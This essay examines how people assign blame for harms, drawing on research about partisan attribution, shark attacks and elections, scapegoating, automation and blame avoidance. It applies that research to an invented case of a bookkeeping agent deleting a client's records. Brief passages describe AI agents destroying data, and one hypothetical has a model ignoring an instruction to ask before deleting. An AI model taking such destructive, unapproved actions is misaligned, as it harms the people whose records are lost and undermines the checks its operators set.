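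The party that controlled the outcome may not want to correct people who blame someone else. De Benedictis-Kessner asked 81 state and local government leaders, all students in a course he taught, about a fictional mayor who refused to spend more on road repairs. On a scale from −100 to 100, they rated the likely effect on his re-election chances at −37 if he clearly appointed the officials in charge of roads, and at −20 if it was unclear who did. When the mayor agreed to the repairs, they expected him to get about as much credit either way. These are officials' guesses about voters, and they may be too optimistic about the credit. But an official who believes them has a reason to leave responsibilities vague. Those responsibilities are already hard to follow, and even de Benedictis-Kessner, who has a doctorate in political science, says he struggles to disentangle them.

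### Distrusting one party from the start

Supporters of rival parties often blame each other's politicians for the same bad result. *Ambiguous Attribution* (Alonso, Martinez-Bravo and colleagues, 2026) shows that people could do this while reasoning correctly if they can't tell who was in control, though researchers usually treat it as bias.

Their model assumes that people use Bayesian updating, revising a belief according to how well each possible explanation predicts the evidence. They tested it with a survey about public healthcare in a country where regional and central governments might both be responsible. People who thought the healthcare was good credited the level of government run by the party they preferred, while those who thought it was bad blamed the level run by the party they disliked. These partisan patterns disappeared where one party ran both levels.

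The following example of this reasoning is invented and not from their paper. Suppose the accounting client thinks there is an 80% chance that the developer is competent and a 40% chance that the firm is. He doesn't know which of them controlled the setting that led to the deletion, so he gives each a 50% chance of having controlled it. He believes a competent controller would have had a 10% chance of losing his records, and an incompetent one a 50% chance.

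Before the loss, he should therefore have expected the following:

- chance of a loss if the developer is in control = (0.8 × 0.1) + (0.2 × 0.5) = 0.18
- chance of a loss if the firm is in control = (0.4 × 0.1) + (0.6 × 0.5) = 0.34

When the records disappear, the client's estimate of the probability that the firm was in control rises from 0.5 to 0.34 / (0.18 + 0.34), or about 0.65. He has learned nothing about who set up the agent, but he suspects the firm more because losing records is the sort of thing he expected from it.

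This also protects the developer's reputation. If he knew the developer had been in control, his trust in it would fall from 0.8 to 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44. But he thinks there is only a 0.346 chance that it was, and if it wasn't, he learns nothing about the developer from the loss and his trust stays at 0.8. His new trust is the average of the two values, weighted by their probabilities: (0.346 × 0.444) + (0.654 × 0.8), or about 0.68. The table gives the same calculation for both companies.

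| Company | Trust before the loss | Trust after, controller unknown | Trust after, if known to be in control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| Firm (deployer) | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.12 |

A second client who started out trusting the firm at 0.8 and the developer at 0.4 would draw the opposite conclusion from the same loss, putting the chance that the developer had been in control at 0.65. Neither client has reasoned incorrectly, but if only one company controlled the setting, one client now suspects the wrong company. A client who trusted both companies equally would still think each was equally likely to have been in control. That corresponds to the healthcare survey's result for places where one party ran both levels of government.

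More accidents of the same kind would not settle the disagreement. Suppose the first client loses his records again and knows that the same company was in control both times, but still can't tell which one it was. His trust in the developer falls only to 0.62, whereas it would fall to 0.14 if he knew that the developer was in control. His trust never drops below 0.6, however many more losses follow. Each loss makes him surer that whoever is in control is incompetent, but he has always thought the firm more likely than the developer to be incompetent. Alonso and colleagues similarly conclude that voters' partisan beliefs are extremely hard to change when it is unclear who is responsible.

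In an experiment, they also told people the official quality of healthcare, and people updated their views in the partisan direction that the model predicts. Two of the same researchers, Martinez-Bravo and Sanz (2022), had found something similar in Spain during the pandemic. In *The Management of the Pandemic and its Effects*, they gave people negative news about performance. In regions where different parties ran the regional and central governments, supporters of the regional government then attributed more responsibility to the central one. The news didn't make people in those regions less willing to vote for the regional government.

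The Boston riders already knew that their trains were late, and they learned from the text who was partly responsible. The people in the healthcare experiment learned how good the service was, but not who controlled it. If people respond to AI incidents the same way, a public register that counts deletions without recording who set the permissions could leave them more divided over whom to blame. Each client would see an entry as more evidence against the group he already distrusted, whether accountants or AI developers.

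### Whether partisan blame is rational or biased

A pattern of blame that rational people could produce can also come from people who aren't being rational. In what Alicke calls blame validation, people blame first and weigh the evidence afterwards. A client who did this would blame the company he disliked, as a rational client could, so his first judgement wouldn't reveal which process he had used.

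Better evidence would reveal whether a client was engaged in blame validation. Suppose a log shows that the firm had told the agent to ask before deleting anything, and that the developer's model did not follow the instruction. A client who trusted the developer but reasoned as in the example above should now lower his trust in it to about 0.44. A client engaged in blame validation would look for reasons to doubt the log, or argue that the firm should never have bought the product.

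León and Orriols, in *Attributing responsibility in devolved contexts*, tried to distinguish people who are unsure who does what from people whose political loyalties shape how they see responsibility. In their survey experiment about the National Health Service in Scotland and Wales, where devolved governments run it, partisanship was the strongest bias in how people assigned responsibility. This confirms that loyalty matters a great deal, but it is weaker evidence that people were being unreasonable, because a Bayesian with strong opinions about the parties would also assign responsibility along party lines.

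An experiment from Spain's economic crisis is harder to explain by rational updating alone. For *Economic crisis, globalization, and partisan bias*, Fernández-Albertos, Kuo and Balcells (2012) surveyed 1,500 Spanish adults in the autumn of 2010. Participants read different statements about the cause of the crisis, some blaming globalisation and others blaming Spain's labour market rules. The statements about globalisation led supporters of the governing Socialist party to excuse the government and put more blame on other European governments. Supporters of the opposition People's Party showed no corresponding change.

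If globalisation is a plausible cause, hearing about it should make anyone a little less sure that the government was at fault. The opposition's supporters may have resisted an argument that helped a government they disliked, or their views may have shifted too little for the survey to detect. They could also have heard the argument many times already, since both main parties had blamed foreign governments and international finance.

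The accounting client's prior distrust most likely comes from his opinion of AI companies. If he believes they release products recklessly, he may blame the developer for a deletion that his accountant could have prevented by changing one permission. If he has also known the accountant for twenty years, he has more reason to blame someone else. Strong enough dislike can even lead people to blame those who had no part in the event.

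### Losses that nobody controlled

In July 1916, sharks killed four people in New Jersey, and the attacks hurt the state's tourism. President Woodrow Wilson ran for re-election that November. The political scientists Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels later argued that voters near the beaches punished him for the attacks.

They compared the change in Wilson's vote share since 1912 in beach counties with the change in the rest of New Jersey. Salon (2022) reports that they put his loss in the affected counties at more than 3 percentage points. Southern Fried Science's *How the summer of sharks reshaped our understanding of US presidential elections* gives their estimate for beach communities as about ten points and quotes them as writing that shark attacks "have no governmental solution". They called this kind of voting blind retrospection. In their view, people in pain will punish the government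 without asking whether it could have helped, as long as somebody offers them a believable story connecting the government to their pain. If so, incumbents have less to gain from good policy.

The evidence has not held up well. In *Do Shark Attacks Influence Presidential Elections?*, Fowler and Hall (2017) collected data on every fatal shark attack in American history and county results for every presidential election from 1872 to 2012, and found no systematic evidence that attacks affect elections. When they analysed the 1916 New Jersey data in other ways, the county result became smaller and statistically weaker. They also corrected Achen and Bartels's errors over towns whose borders had changed, which considerably shrank the result for beach towns in Ocean County. That result didn't hold in the other beach counties.

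They also ran placebo tests, which apply the same comparison to elections without shark attacks. Beach counties can swing differently from inland ones for many reasons, so some gap will often appear anyway. Good Authority's *Do shark attacks influence elections?* explains that Achen and Bartels had reported a p-value of about 0.01, meaning that a gap as large as theirs would appear in about one in 100 elections if sharks had no effect. The placebo tests suggested that it would appear in about one in three.

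Achen and Bartels replied that their claim was about one summer in New Jersey, not about shark attacks and presidential elections in general, so the other attacks in the century and a half that Fowler and Hall examined had no real bearing on it. This is a fair answer to the national analysis, since a single swimmer's death in a quiet year may give voters no story about the government, but it doesn't answer the placebo tests, which concern the 1916 result itself.

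The two sides were further apart than Southern Fried Science suggests when it describes them as eventually agreeing that the 1916 attacks probably cost Wilson some votes but that shark attacks in general don't matter. An abstract by Fowler and Hall, included in Andrew Gelman's blog post about the dispute, *Just when you thought it was safe to go back* (2019), concludes that any effect on presidential elections "appears to be substantively negligible". Researchers are still arguing about the case, and *Beaches or Boarding?* (2026) returns to it with attention to the damage the attacks did to tourism.

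College football is a purer test because nobody expects politicians to affect the results. Earlier studies reported that incumbents did worse after the local team lost. *Irrelevant Events like College Football Games Do Not Likely Influence Elections*, a post on the Journal of Politics blog, disputes this. *How Should We Think about Replicating Observational Studies?*, a reply to two of the critics, accepts that the evidence for such effects is weaker than earlier research suggested, but argues that the critics overstate their case.

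### When it makes sense to punish after a disaster

Even if disasters do cost incumbents votes, voters may not be making a mistake, as Scott Ashworth, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and Amanda Friedenberg argued in *Learning about Voter Rationality* (2018). A government can't prevent a hurricane, but it can maintain the flood defences, and voters may not discover whether it has done so until the hurricane arrives.

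This can lower the average incumbent's vote even when every voter judges correctly. Suppose 80 of 100 accounting firms keep working backups and 20 don't. Clients can't tell which are which, but they stay with their accountants because most firms are careful. Then a power surge at a shared data centre wipes all the live records. The 80 careful firms restore theirs within hours, but the other 20 can't, and they lose their clients. A researcher who compared these 100 firms with others that had no surge would find that an event outside their control had reduced their business by a fifth. But the clients who left had good reason to, because the surge revealed that their firms had been careless all along.

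The effect can also go the other way. If clients had assumed that most accountants were careless and were about to leave, the surge would have shown them which ones to keep. Ashworth and his colleagues conclude that researchers can't infer that voters are irrational just because an uncontrollable event changed an election result.

Shark attacks are a hard case for this argument, which is presumably why Achen and Bartels chose them. It is hard to see how voters could learn anything about a president's preparations from a fatal shark attack. They could have learned something from how he treated the resorts afterwards, but then they would have been judging his response, not the attacks.

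The same distinction applies to the accounting client's loss. If a hardware fault destroyed his records while the bookkeeping agent was working on them, neither the agent nor its developer caused the deletion, so blaming them would be a mistake. He could still reasonably blame the firm if the fault revealed that it had no backups. If the firm restored everything by the afternoon and he left anyway, he would be punishing it for an event outside its control, as Achen and Bartels accused New Jersey voters of doing to their government.

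Few losses involving AI agents are likely to be as far beyond human control as a shark attack, because people decide what permissions an agent has and how backups are stored. The PocketOS deletion, for example, exposed a flaw in Railway's backup design that Railway could have fixed at any time. A client told that "nobody could have prevented this" should therefore ask what the firm and the developer had done to limit the damage.

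## When blame falls on uninvolved groups

So far, the accounting client has considered only parties with some connection to his records, but people also blame groups with none. Scapegoating means blaming or punishing a person or group for a harm that others caused. Some people do it because they are mistaken about the cause, but others punish a bystander they know is innocent.

The bookkeeping agent could lead people to scapegoat uninvolved groups if it deletes more records, or if it works so well that the firm lays off its bookkeepers. Most of the research concerns economic hardship and lost jobs rather than accidents like deleted records.

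### Motives for blaming a bystander

In 1939 the psychologist John Dollard and his colleagues proposed that frustration makes people aggressive. If people can't reach whoever frustrated them, they may attack a weaker target instead. On this theory, a laid-off bookkeeper who can't hurt the AI developer might turn on immigrants in her town, even if she doesn't believe they cost her the job.

Rothschild, Landau and colleagues (2012), in *A Dual-Motive Model of Scapegoating*, propose two other motives. People who feel partly responsible for a harm may blame somebody else to relieve their guilt. When a harm has no clear cause, people may also blame somebody to regain a sense of control, because an enemy is easier to understand and oppose than chance.

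To test this, researchers had 61 American students read one of three versions of an article about climate change. One version blamed young Americans like them, one blamed middle-aged Americans, and one said that scientists didn't know the cause. Each student then wrote about either something that made them feel like a good person or something in their life that they fully controlled. Finally, they rated how much international corporations deserved blame and punishment for climate change, on a scale from 1 to 6.

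| Cause given in the article | Blame after writing about being good | Blame after writing about control |
|---|---|---|
| Young Americans | 2.90 | 4.15 |
| Unknown | 4.37 | 2.92 |
| Middle-aged Americans | 3.52 | 3.38 |

Students who read that their own age group was at fault blamed corporations less if they had just written about their own good qualities. Students who read that the cause was unknown blamed corporations less if they had written about something they controlled. These results fit the two motives, but each average comes from only about ten students.

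In another experiment, with 64 students, a scapegoat relieved guilt only if it seemed capable of causing the harm. Among students who read that their age group was at fault for climate change, those then asked about oil companies felt less guilty than those asked about the Amish, a religious community that few people would blame for it. But among students who read that the cause was unknown, those asked about oil companies felt guiltier, which the model didn't predict.

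Oil companies do contribute to climate change, so blaming them isn't clearly scapegoating. A later paper by Rothschild, Landau and colleagues, *Displacing blame over the ingroup's harming of a disadvantaged group*, used illegal immigrants as the potential scapegoat for the suffering of working-class Americans, which is closer to the laid-off bookkeeper's case.

Political leaders can also suggest whom to blame. A politician who tells the bookkeeper that immigrants are taking people's jobs gives her an explanation, someone to be angry with and a policy to vote for.

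### Lynchings and the price of cotton

For decades, the best-known evidence for displaced frustration came from lynchings in the American South. In 1940 Carl Hovland and Robert Sears reported that mobs had killed more Black people in years when cotton prices were low and the economy was weak. They argued that hard times made people aggressive towards vulnerable groups, even groups that nobody blamed for the economy.

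Green, Glaser and Rich (1998), in *From Lynching to Gay Bashing*, re-examined this evidence. Lynchings and the economy both followed long trends, which can make them appear connected even if they are unrelated. Researchers in 1988 had removed the trends and still found a correlation of −0.42 between an index of the national economy and lynchings, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. Green and colleagues reproduced that figure, then changed one analytical choice at a time.

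| Analysis | Correlation between the economy and lynchings |
|---|---|
| 1988 method, for 1882 to 1930 | −0.42 |
| Leaving out the last ten years | −0.22 |
| Using the number of lynchings, not its logarithm | −0.20 |
| Measuring the economy by growth in output per person | −0.17 |
| Adding the years up to 1938 | −0.13 |

The logarithm measures proportional change, so a rise from 5 lynchings to 10 counts as much as a rise from 50 to 100. This gives more weight to the 1920s, when there were fewer lynchings. Cotton prices had little or no relationship with lynchings in most versions.

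The Great Depression is even harder for the theory to explain. American output per person fell by 8.5% between 1930 and 1931 and by another 15.4% the following year. Lynchings also fell, from 20 to 12 and then to 6.

Green and colleagues also compared monthly unemployment in New York City with police records of hate crimes against five groups from 1987 to 1995, when unemployment ranged from about 4% to 13%. They looked for a link in the same month and in each of the following 12 months, which makes 65 correlations. Four were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce about three, and two of those four linked higher unemployment to fewer hate crimes.

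Green and colleagues suggest that anger may fade too quickly for a recession to cause this kind of violence. In one early experiment, rats attacked a nearby target two seconds after an electric shock, but not after six. Lynchings and many hate crimes involve groups, which need time to organise. Leaders can sustain anger by repeatedly blaming a particular group, and Green and colleagues cite the propaganda about Black workers that preceded the 1917 riots in St. Louis. But officials who defended lynching usually accused Black people of immorality, not of causing economic hardship.

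The evidence that organised groups matter is mixed as well. *Hate Groups and Hate Crime*, which compares US states between 2002 and 2008, finds little sign that hate groups are associated with more hate crime, and only weak evidence that economic hardship is. But violence is an extreme response, and lynching and police records don't show milder ones. A bookkeeper who blames immigrants for losing her job, for example, might only vote for tighter borders.

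### Punishing a bystander in Slovakia

An experiment can show scapegoating more clearly, because the researcher can ensure that participants know who caused the harm. *Shifting Punishment onto Minorities* (Bauer, Cahlíková and colleagues, 2023) reports such an experiment, conducted in eastern Slovakia with 337 students from the Slovak majority.

Each student made decisions about three strangers, a wrongdoer, a victim and a bystander, who had earned €8 each. The wrongdoer could destroy some or all of the victim's earnings but gained nothing by doing so. The bystander had no part in this and didn't know the wrongdoer. For each amount the wrongdoer might destroy, the student could take money from the bystander, at a cost of 10 cents per euro. Photographs showed whether the bystander came from the Slovak majority or from the Roma, a poorer minority that faces widespread discrimination. The victim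 always came from the majority.

About 23% of the students punished the bystander. When the wrongdoer destroyed nothing, the students treated Roma and majority bystanders alike. For each euro the wrongdoer destroyed, they took on average about 8 cents more from a majority bystander and 16 cents more from a Roma one. If the victim lost all €8, that adds about €0.64 to a majority bystander's punishment and €1.28 to a Roma bystander's.

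The students could not have been confused about who was responsible, because the instructions made it clear. They also weren't punishing the Roma collectively for another Roma person's wrongdoing, since they took more from Roma bystanders even when the wrongdoer came from the majority. A separate sample of 484 Roma participants also punished bystanders, but they punished majority bystanders no more severely than Roma ones.

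Bauer and colleagues can't say why the students did this. Seeing an injustice may have weakened the students' self-control or made their own unkindness seem more acceptable. They may also have resented a Roma worker ending up with more money than the victim. The experiment also can't separate prejudice about ethnicity from prejudice about poverty.

The result supports the idea of displaced frustration better than the lynching records do, perhaps because the students could act at once, without organising anything. However, they couldn't punish the wrongdoer in this task. In a separate task where they could, a given increase in harm raised their punishment about five times as much. Nobody had both options at once, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would still punish a bystander if they could punish the wrongdoer instead.

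### Workers whose jobs a machine could do

The Slovak students knew that the bystander was innocent, but a laid-off worker often can't tell why she lost her job. Her employer may have bought new software, lost customers to imports and hired cheaper staff in the same year. Wu (2021) argues in *Misattributed blame* that American workers blame immigrants and foreign workers for insecurity that comes largely from automation. In a 2016 national survey on the most important problem facing the country, only three of 3,650 answers mentioned automation or technology.

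Wu matched the jobs of people in that survey with estimates of how likely computers were to take over each occupation, from 0 (no risk) to 1 (certain). She tested whether people in riskier jobs were more hostile to immigration, trade and outsourcing. Her controls included age, education, income, party, nationalism, attitudes to other ethnic groups and the number of immigrants living nearby. The table gives her estimates of how job risk relates to each attitude. Higher numbers mean more hostility.

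| Attitude | All workers, no controls | All workers, with controls | Workers in jobs sheltered from trade, with controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants less immigration | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Opposes free trade agreements | 0.75 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Wants government to discourage outsourcing | 0.06 (not significant) | 0.20 (not significant) | 0.55 |

These numbers are changes in log odds from ordered logistic regressions. A coefficient of 0.46 multiplies the odds of a more hostile answer by about 1.58 (e^0.46). If half the workers in the safest jobs wanted less immigration, the model would predict about 61% among otherwise similar workers in the riskiest jobs. The equivalent figure for opposing trade agreements is 58%. Most jobs lie between these extremes, so the typical difference is smaller.

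The result for outsourcing may be weak because 70% of people already wanted the government to discourage it, which left little variation to explain.

In the last column, Wu checks whether people in risky jobs oppose trade because it really does threaten them. The column covers only people such as teachers, firefighters and restaurant servers, who face little competition from imports. Among them, those in riskier jobs were still more opposed to trade. The test is less persuasive for immigration, since a restaurant server may well compete with immigrants for work.

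### Why the correlation doesn't prove misplaced blame

Wu used survey questions about people's views on trade and immigration, not about whom they blamed for their insecurity. People in risky jobs may dislike immigration for reasons unrelated to work. Her estimate for immigration fell from 0.82 to 0.46 when she added controls, so other differences between workers seem to explain a good part of the link. Differences the survey didn't measure could explain more of it.

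Trade can also hurt people whose jobs are sheltered from it. If imports close the factory in a small town, the restaurant loses customers and the school loses tax revenue. A server at the restaurant might oppose trade agreements because she correctly understands that imports hurt its business.

Someone who knows that a machine threatens her job may still want less immigration out of self-interest. If she expects to be looking for work soon, she has a reason to want fewer competitors, whatever caused the layoff. She might be wrong about the economics of immigration, but she wouldn't be wrong about what threatens her job.

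Workers may not blame immigrants simply because they overlook automation. In three experiments, Baobao Zhang, a political scientist then at MIT, showed participants evidence that automation was by far the greater risk to jobs. Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019) reports that they kept their anti-immigration and anti-trade views. The evidence also did not increase support for policies that would prepare workers for new technology, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *No Rage Against Machines* (2019).

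This counts against the simplest version of Wu's argument, in which people just lack information. It fits a version in which political loyalties or years of campaign messages sustain the blame, because a short experiment is unlikely to undo their effects. It fits equally well with the possibility that these views never had much to do with job losses.

### Why offshoring angers people more than automation

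Baccini, Ciobanu and Pelc, in *Why Different Economic Shocks Have Different Political Effects*, think the political effects of a shock depend on who gains from it. Foreign workers get the jobs when a company moves a factory abroad, but no rival group seems to benefit when it installs robots.

Researchers asked 3,505 American adults to imagine that a local company was laying off 1,000 people because it was moving production abroad, replacing workers with new technology or going bankrupt. Participants then rated how well different types of politician would prevent such layoffs. The researchers were most interested in support for leaders who accept that force is sometimes necessary, don't feel bound by rules, and help local people even if that upsets others in the country.

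Support for such leaders averaged 5.01 out of 10 after the bankruptcy story. The offshoring story raised it by 0.21 and the automation story by only 0.04, which was not statistically significant. The difference between offshoring and automation was significant but small on a ten-point scale. Both stories also made people more likely to say that political leaders should prevent the layoffs than they were after the bankruptcy story, and the effect of offshoring was about twice that of automation.

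Baccini and colleagues argue that white Americans in particular see offshoring as a loss to their own group. Participants guessed how many of the 1,000 workers would be non-white. The more white workers they imagined losing their jobs to offshoring, the more the offshoring story increased their support for these leaders. Their guesses about the race of workers who lost their jobs to automation had no significant effect.

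This part of the evidence is less convincing. For offshoring, white participants guessed about 56 fewer non-white workers than other participants did, and for automation about 50 fewer, so they saw the two in nearly the same way. The estimates of how much these guesses mattered are also too imprecise to show a difference between offshoring and automation.

Politicians have their own reasons to blame imports rather than automation for job losses. Chaudoin and Mangini (2021) argue that economic nationalists dislike the job losses from automation but like the self-sufficiency that home-grown technology brings. Nationalists have no such mixed feelings about imports, so a populist politician can unite supporters by attacking imports, while attacking robots would divide them.

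AI may become an easier target for blame. Few people could name the company that made a factory's robots, but many have heard of the largest AI developers and the people who run them. A politician could present AI layoffs as a transfer from workers to those companies, or to a foreign country if the model came from abroad. In *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI) and globalization*, Magistro, Borwein and colleagues ask whether AI will provoke a backlash as globalisation did. They ran a conjoint experiment, which randomly varies several features of a scenario at once to show how people weigh them. Their 6,000 respondents in the United States and Canada considered offshoring and generative AI, both of which can lower prices and create jobs but also put people out of work. Such an experiment can show which trade-offs people will accept, but someone who accepts a trade-off may still blame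 an outsider after losing her own job.

### Whom people blame now that AI is in the news

In 2016, Wu could reasonably assume that most people weren't thinking about automation, but that is no longer true. In March 2026, 70% of Americans told Quinnipiac University (2026) that AI was likely to reduce the number of job opportunities, and Gallup (2026) found that 79% expected it to reduce the number of jobs.

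AI isn't yet a dominant political issue, though. In a March survey of 6,594 people by Blue Rose Research (2026), 57% said AI was moving too fast. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollsters Find*, which reports on the firm's polling, says AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in importance but had risen more than any other over the past year. Nearly four in five people worried that the government had no plan to protect workers from AI job losses. This complaint is about the government, which didn't build the technology but could address its effects.

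Some people hold companies responsible. In Change Research's *Where Americans Stand on AI and the Workforce*, one man over 65 said big companies "don't care" about the young people AI is displacing. He called this "the replacement that people should be worried about", which may be a criticism of people who fear being replaced by immigrants. Respondents to a CBS News poll thought AI companies encourage the use of AI for reasons ranging from making everyday tasks easier to replacing human workers altogether.

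These answers suggest that people might blame AI companies and employers, but none of the questions asked them to choose among immigrants, foreign countries, employers and AI companies. Someone can expect AI to destroy jobs in general and still blame immigrants for the loss of her own. The polls undermine Wu's premise that people overlook automation, but they don't show that people have stopped blaming outsiders.

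People may also be making the opposite mistake, blaming AI for job losses it didn't cause. In Axios' *Youth poll* (2026), published in August, 27% of Americans aged 18 to 34 believed that they or someone they knew had lost a job because an employer replaced them with AI. Axios adds that research suggests AI causes a smaller share of job losses. The respondents could still be right, because one laid-off worker may have dozens of friends who all say yes. But a worker who lost her job in an ordinary downturn might now blame AI, just as an earlier worker might have blamed immigrants.

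Party loyalty could determine which explanation a person hears for harm caused by AI. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which beliefs about AI's economic effects tended to follow existing political divisions in North America. The researchers warn that politicians could easily exploit this.

### A lost job and a lost database

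Job losses are easy to blame on scapegoats. They build up over months or years and have several causes, and no single company is responsible for all of them. Even the accounting firm's partners may not know whether they would have kept a bookkeeper if they hadn't bought the agent. A worker who wants an explanation can choose from many, and she may not learn for years, if ever, that she blamed the wrong one.

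When a client's records are deleted, it happens at a particular time on a system that somebody owns, so the client has a firm to complain to and investigators can look for a log. After the PocketOS deletion, reports soon named the coding agent, the model and the cloud host. People can still divide the blame badly among the companies involved, but they have less need to find an outsider to blame.

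A named company may not be enough, however. Some of the Slovak students punished an innocent bystander when they had no way to punish the wrongdoer. If people do this because the wrongdoer is out of reach, the risk of scapegoating after an AI incident is probably highest when nobody can identify who ran the agent, or when the courts can't reach that person or company. Suppose an agent empties hundreds of accounts at a local bank and the police can't trace its operator. If Rothschild and colleagues are right that a scapegoat has to seem capable of the harm, people would be more likely to suspect foreign programmers than farm workers. A politician who already wanted to restrict visas for programmers could encourage that suspicion.

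That example is speculative, because none of the studies described here tested whether people blame an uninvolved group after an incident with an AI agent. Carro and Lagnado's participants, who read about a similar theft, could assign blame only to the parties the researchers listed. A simple test would add an uninvolved group to the list and vary whether anyone could identify and punish the user.

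## How companies and officials direct blame

To win votes, a politician may encourage people to blame an innocent group. Officials and companies that expect to be blamed themselves have a more urgent reason to influence who gets blamed. Political scientists call this behavior blame avoidance and have studied it mostly in governments.

### Ways to avoid blame

Weaver (1986) argued in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* that politicians care more about avoiding blame for unpopular actions than about claiming credit for popular ones. He attributed this to voters' negativity bias, their tendency to react more strongly to losses than to gains. A minister who shortens hospital waits by a month in one town and lengthens them by a month in another can expect to lose more votes in the second town than she wins in the first. Politicians therefore keep awkward subjects off the agenda, pass decisions to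 others, look for scapegoats, or switch to the popular side.

Christopher Hood's book *The Blame Game* (2011) sorts tactics for avoiding blame by what the official changes. Presentational strategies change the story, for example by denying that anything serious happened or by pointing to another culprit. Agency strategies change who is formally responsible, usually by handing a task to a contractor or an independent board before anything goes wrong. Policy strategies change how people do the work, for example by having officials follow a checklist, so that nobody has to defend a personal judgement.

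Once the client's records are gone, the accounting firm can only change how it presents the loss. Before it bought the bookkeeping agent, it could also have used the other strategies, by hiring an outside vendor to run the agent and requiring an employee to approve each batch of changes.

Officials are selective about whom they blame. In *The politics of distributing blame and credit*, Schonhage, Baekgaard and Geys (2024) surveyed 1,073 local politicians in Norway about primary schools, which the politicians could influence. The politicians held school staff mainly responsible for both good and bad results, and they didn't use the results to attack rival local parties. But they readily blamed higher levels of government for bad results, especially when other parties were in charge.

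Deflecting blame can also be a mistake. Miller and Reeves (2022), in *Pass the Buck or the Buck Stops Here?*, compared elected leaders who accepted responsibility for a crisis with leaders who shifted it to others, such as bureaucrats. Citizens thought more highly of the leadership of those who accepted it. Accepting responsibility may help elected leaders more than companies. A company that admits fault after an accident may win some respect from the public, but the victims' lawyers can use the admission against it.

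### The Berlin S-Bahn crisis

In 2009 Berlin's commuter railway, the S-Bahn, nearly stopped running. The city paid for the service, a subsidiary of Deutsche Bahn ran it, and the federal government owned Deutsche Bahn. Passengers could reasonably have blamed any of the three.

The Local's *Berlin S-Bahn debacle may cost Deutsche Bahn dearly* (2009) reports that a new safety problem left only 25% of the fleet in service during the worst week, in September. Berlin's mayor, Klaus Wowereit, told a broadcaster that "the privatisation was obviously taken too seriously here", referring to Deutsche Bahn's earlier plans to sell shares to the public. The city also cut its payment for the month from €20 million to €5 million.

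Wowereit blamed the missing trains on profit-seeking, which directed blame towards Deutsche Bahn and its federal owner. The contract helped him because the city had paid for the trains but had not run them, so by withholding money he could act as a wronged customer. His explanation was convenient for him, though he may well have been right about the cause. But the city had hired the operator, so passengers could also have asked how well the city had supervised the contract.

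Researchers who later analysed media coverage of the crisis found that the organisations under attack mostly tried to shift blame to one another. They also changed their public line as the crisis went on, but this helped them less over time. The complicated chain of delegation limited their options, perhaps because everyone in it knew what the others had agreed to and could contradict them.

### The same tactics with AI

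An organisation that uses AI can say that the system made the decision. Killoran and Park (2026), in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, warn that this claim hides the human judgements that went into the system's data, design and deployment. They add that investigators of air accidents and harmful drugs can also rarely trace every cause, but still hold people responsible for their decisions. California, however, has barred defendants from arguing in court that an AI caused a harm autonomously.

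A company can instead argue that the user should have been more careful. Killoran and Park cite news coverage from February 2026 of outages at Amazon's cloud business, which a report had linked to an AI coding tool. Amazon blamed both on "user error". An engineer who gives a tool more access than it needs has made an error, but someone else may have decided that the tool could use that access without a second check.

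Other organisations say that the software only gave advice and a human made the final decision. To test this, an outsider would need to know what the human did when the advice was wrong. Suppose an employee reviews 500 of the bookkeeping agent's proposals and rejects one. She may be approving almost everything regardless of quality, or the agent may nearly always be right. If an auditor finds that 20 of the proposals were bad and she caught only one of them, the firm can hardly claim that her judgement decided the outcome. She would risk becoming a moral crumple zone, a person who takes the blame for a system she had little control over.

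Companies can prepare these arguments in advance through their contracts. A vendor whose terms require customers to check every output can blame a customer who doesn't. Contracts can also shift the cost of harm. Suppose the accounting firm pays a vendor $500 a month for the agent, under a contract that limits the vendor's liability to one year's fees, and the agent destroys records worth $90,000 to the client. If the firm compensates him in full, it can recover only $6,000 from the vendor and must bear the other $84,000, even if the vendor was entirely at fault. That limit gives the firm a reason to resist paying the client, who never saw the contract and may never learn about it.

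Killoran and Park think people's complaints about an AI can help investigators find out what went wrong, so people who blame the AI aren't necessarily falling for an excuse. "I don't know how it works" suggests the organisation explained the system badly. "I couldn't change what it decided" suggests it took too much authority away from people. Complaints that the AI should never have been able to do something suggest it crossed a moral line, which a technical repair may not settle. This is a sensible way to sort complaints, but Killoran and Park don't test whether it leads investigators to the right fault. For example, a client may be right that he doesn't understand the agent, even though his records disappeared because of a permission that everyone at the firm understood.

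### Whether an algorithm protects the official who follows it

Software now advises judges, police forces and welfare offices, and legal scholars have worried about how this affects who gets blamed for bad decisions. An official who follows bad advice could blame the algorithm, while one who overrides the software and turns out to be wrong has ignored a warning that is on file. If so, it is safer for officials to agree with the software, whatever they think of the case.

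Experiments published in 2024 tested both worries on Americans. In the main experiment, 2,765 people read about a judge who gave probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then killed a pedestrian while driving drunk again. In some versions, the judge had decided alone. In others, the judge had followed or rejected advice from an algorithm, a probation officer or both.

Participants blamed a judge who followed the algorithm slightly more than one who decided alone, by about 9 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers had predicted that they would blame that judge less. Rejecting the algorithm's advice to jail the driver increased the judge's blame by about 6 points. Participants also blamed the algorithm when it had recommended probation, but they didn't blame the judge any less. Advice from the probation officer had much the same effect as the algorithm's.

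A follow-up with 1,423 people found smaller differences in the same direction, but they were not statistically significant. The safest conclusion is that the algorithm neither reduced the blame on the judge nor added much to it. In the follow-up, participants who read that the judge had followed the algorithm were more likely to think the judge should have relied on personal judgement, and people who thought so assigned more blame. This may explain why the algorithm did not reduce blame. Participants who trusted experts most were harsher on a judge who had overruled the algorithm.

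Results from other countries are mixed. In a survey experiment, 1,098 Chinese citizens blamed the authorities less for administrative errors when AI had made the decision or helped with it. In the Netherlands, 2,483 participants held public organisations just as responsible for discrimination by an algorithm as for discrimination by a human, but more responsible when the organisation had developed the algorithm itself than when it had come from outside. Organisations may therefore shift some blame by buying an algorithm instead of developing one, as Hood's account of delegation would predict.

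The studies differ in country, in the kind of harm and in whether participants judged a person or an organisation, so it is hard to say why their results disagree. Using an AI system may protect judges from blame less than it protects most other officials, because people expect judges to make their own decisions and may not expect this of a clerk who processes forms.

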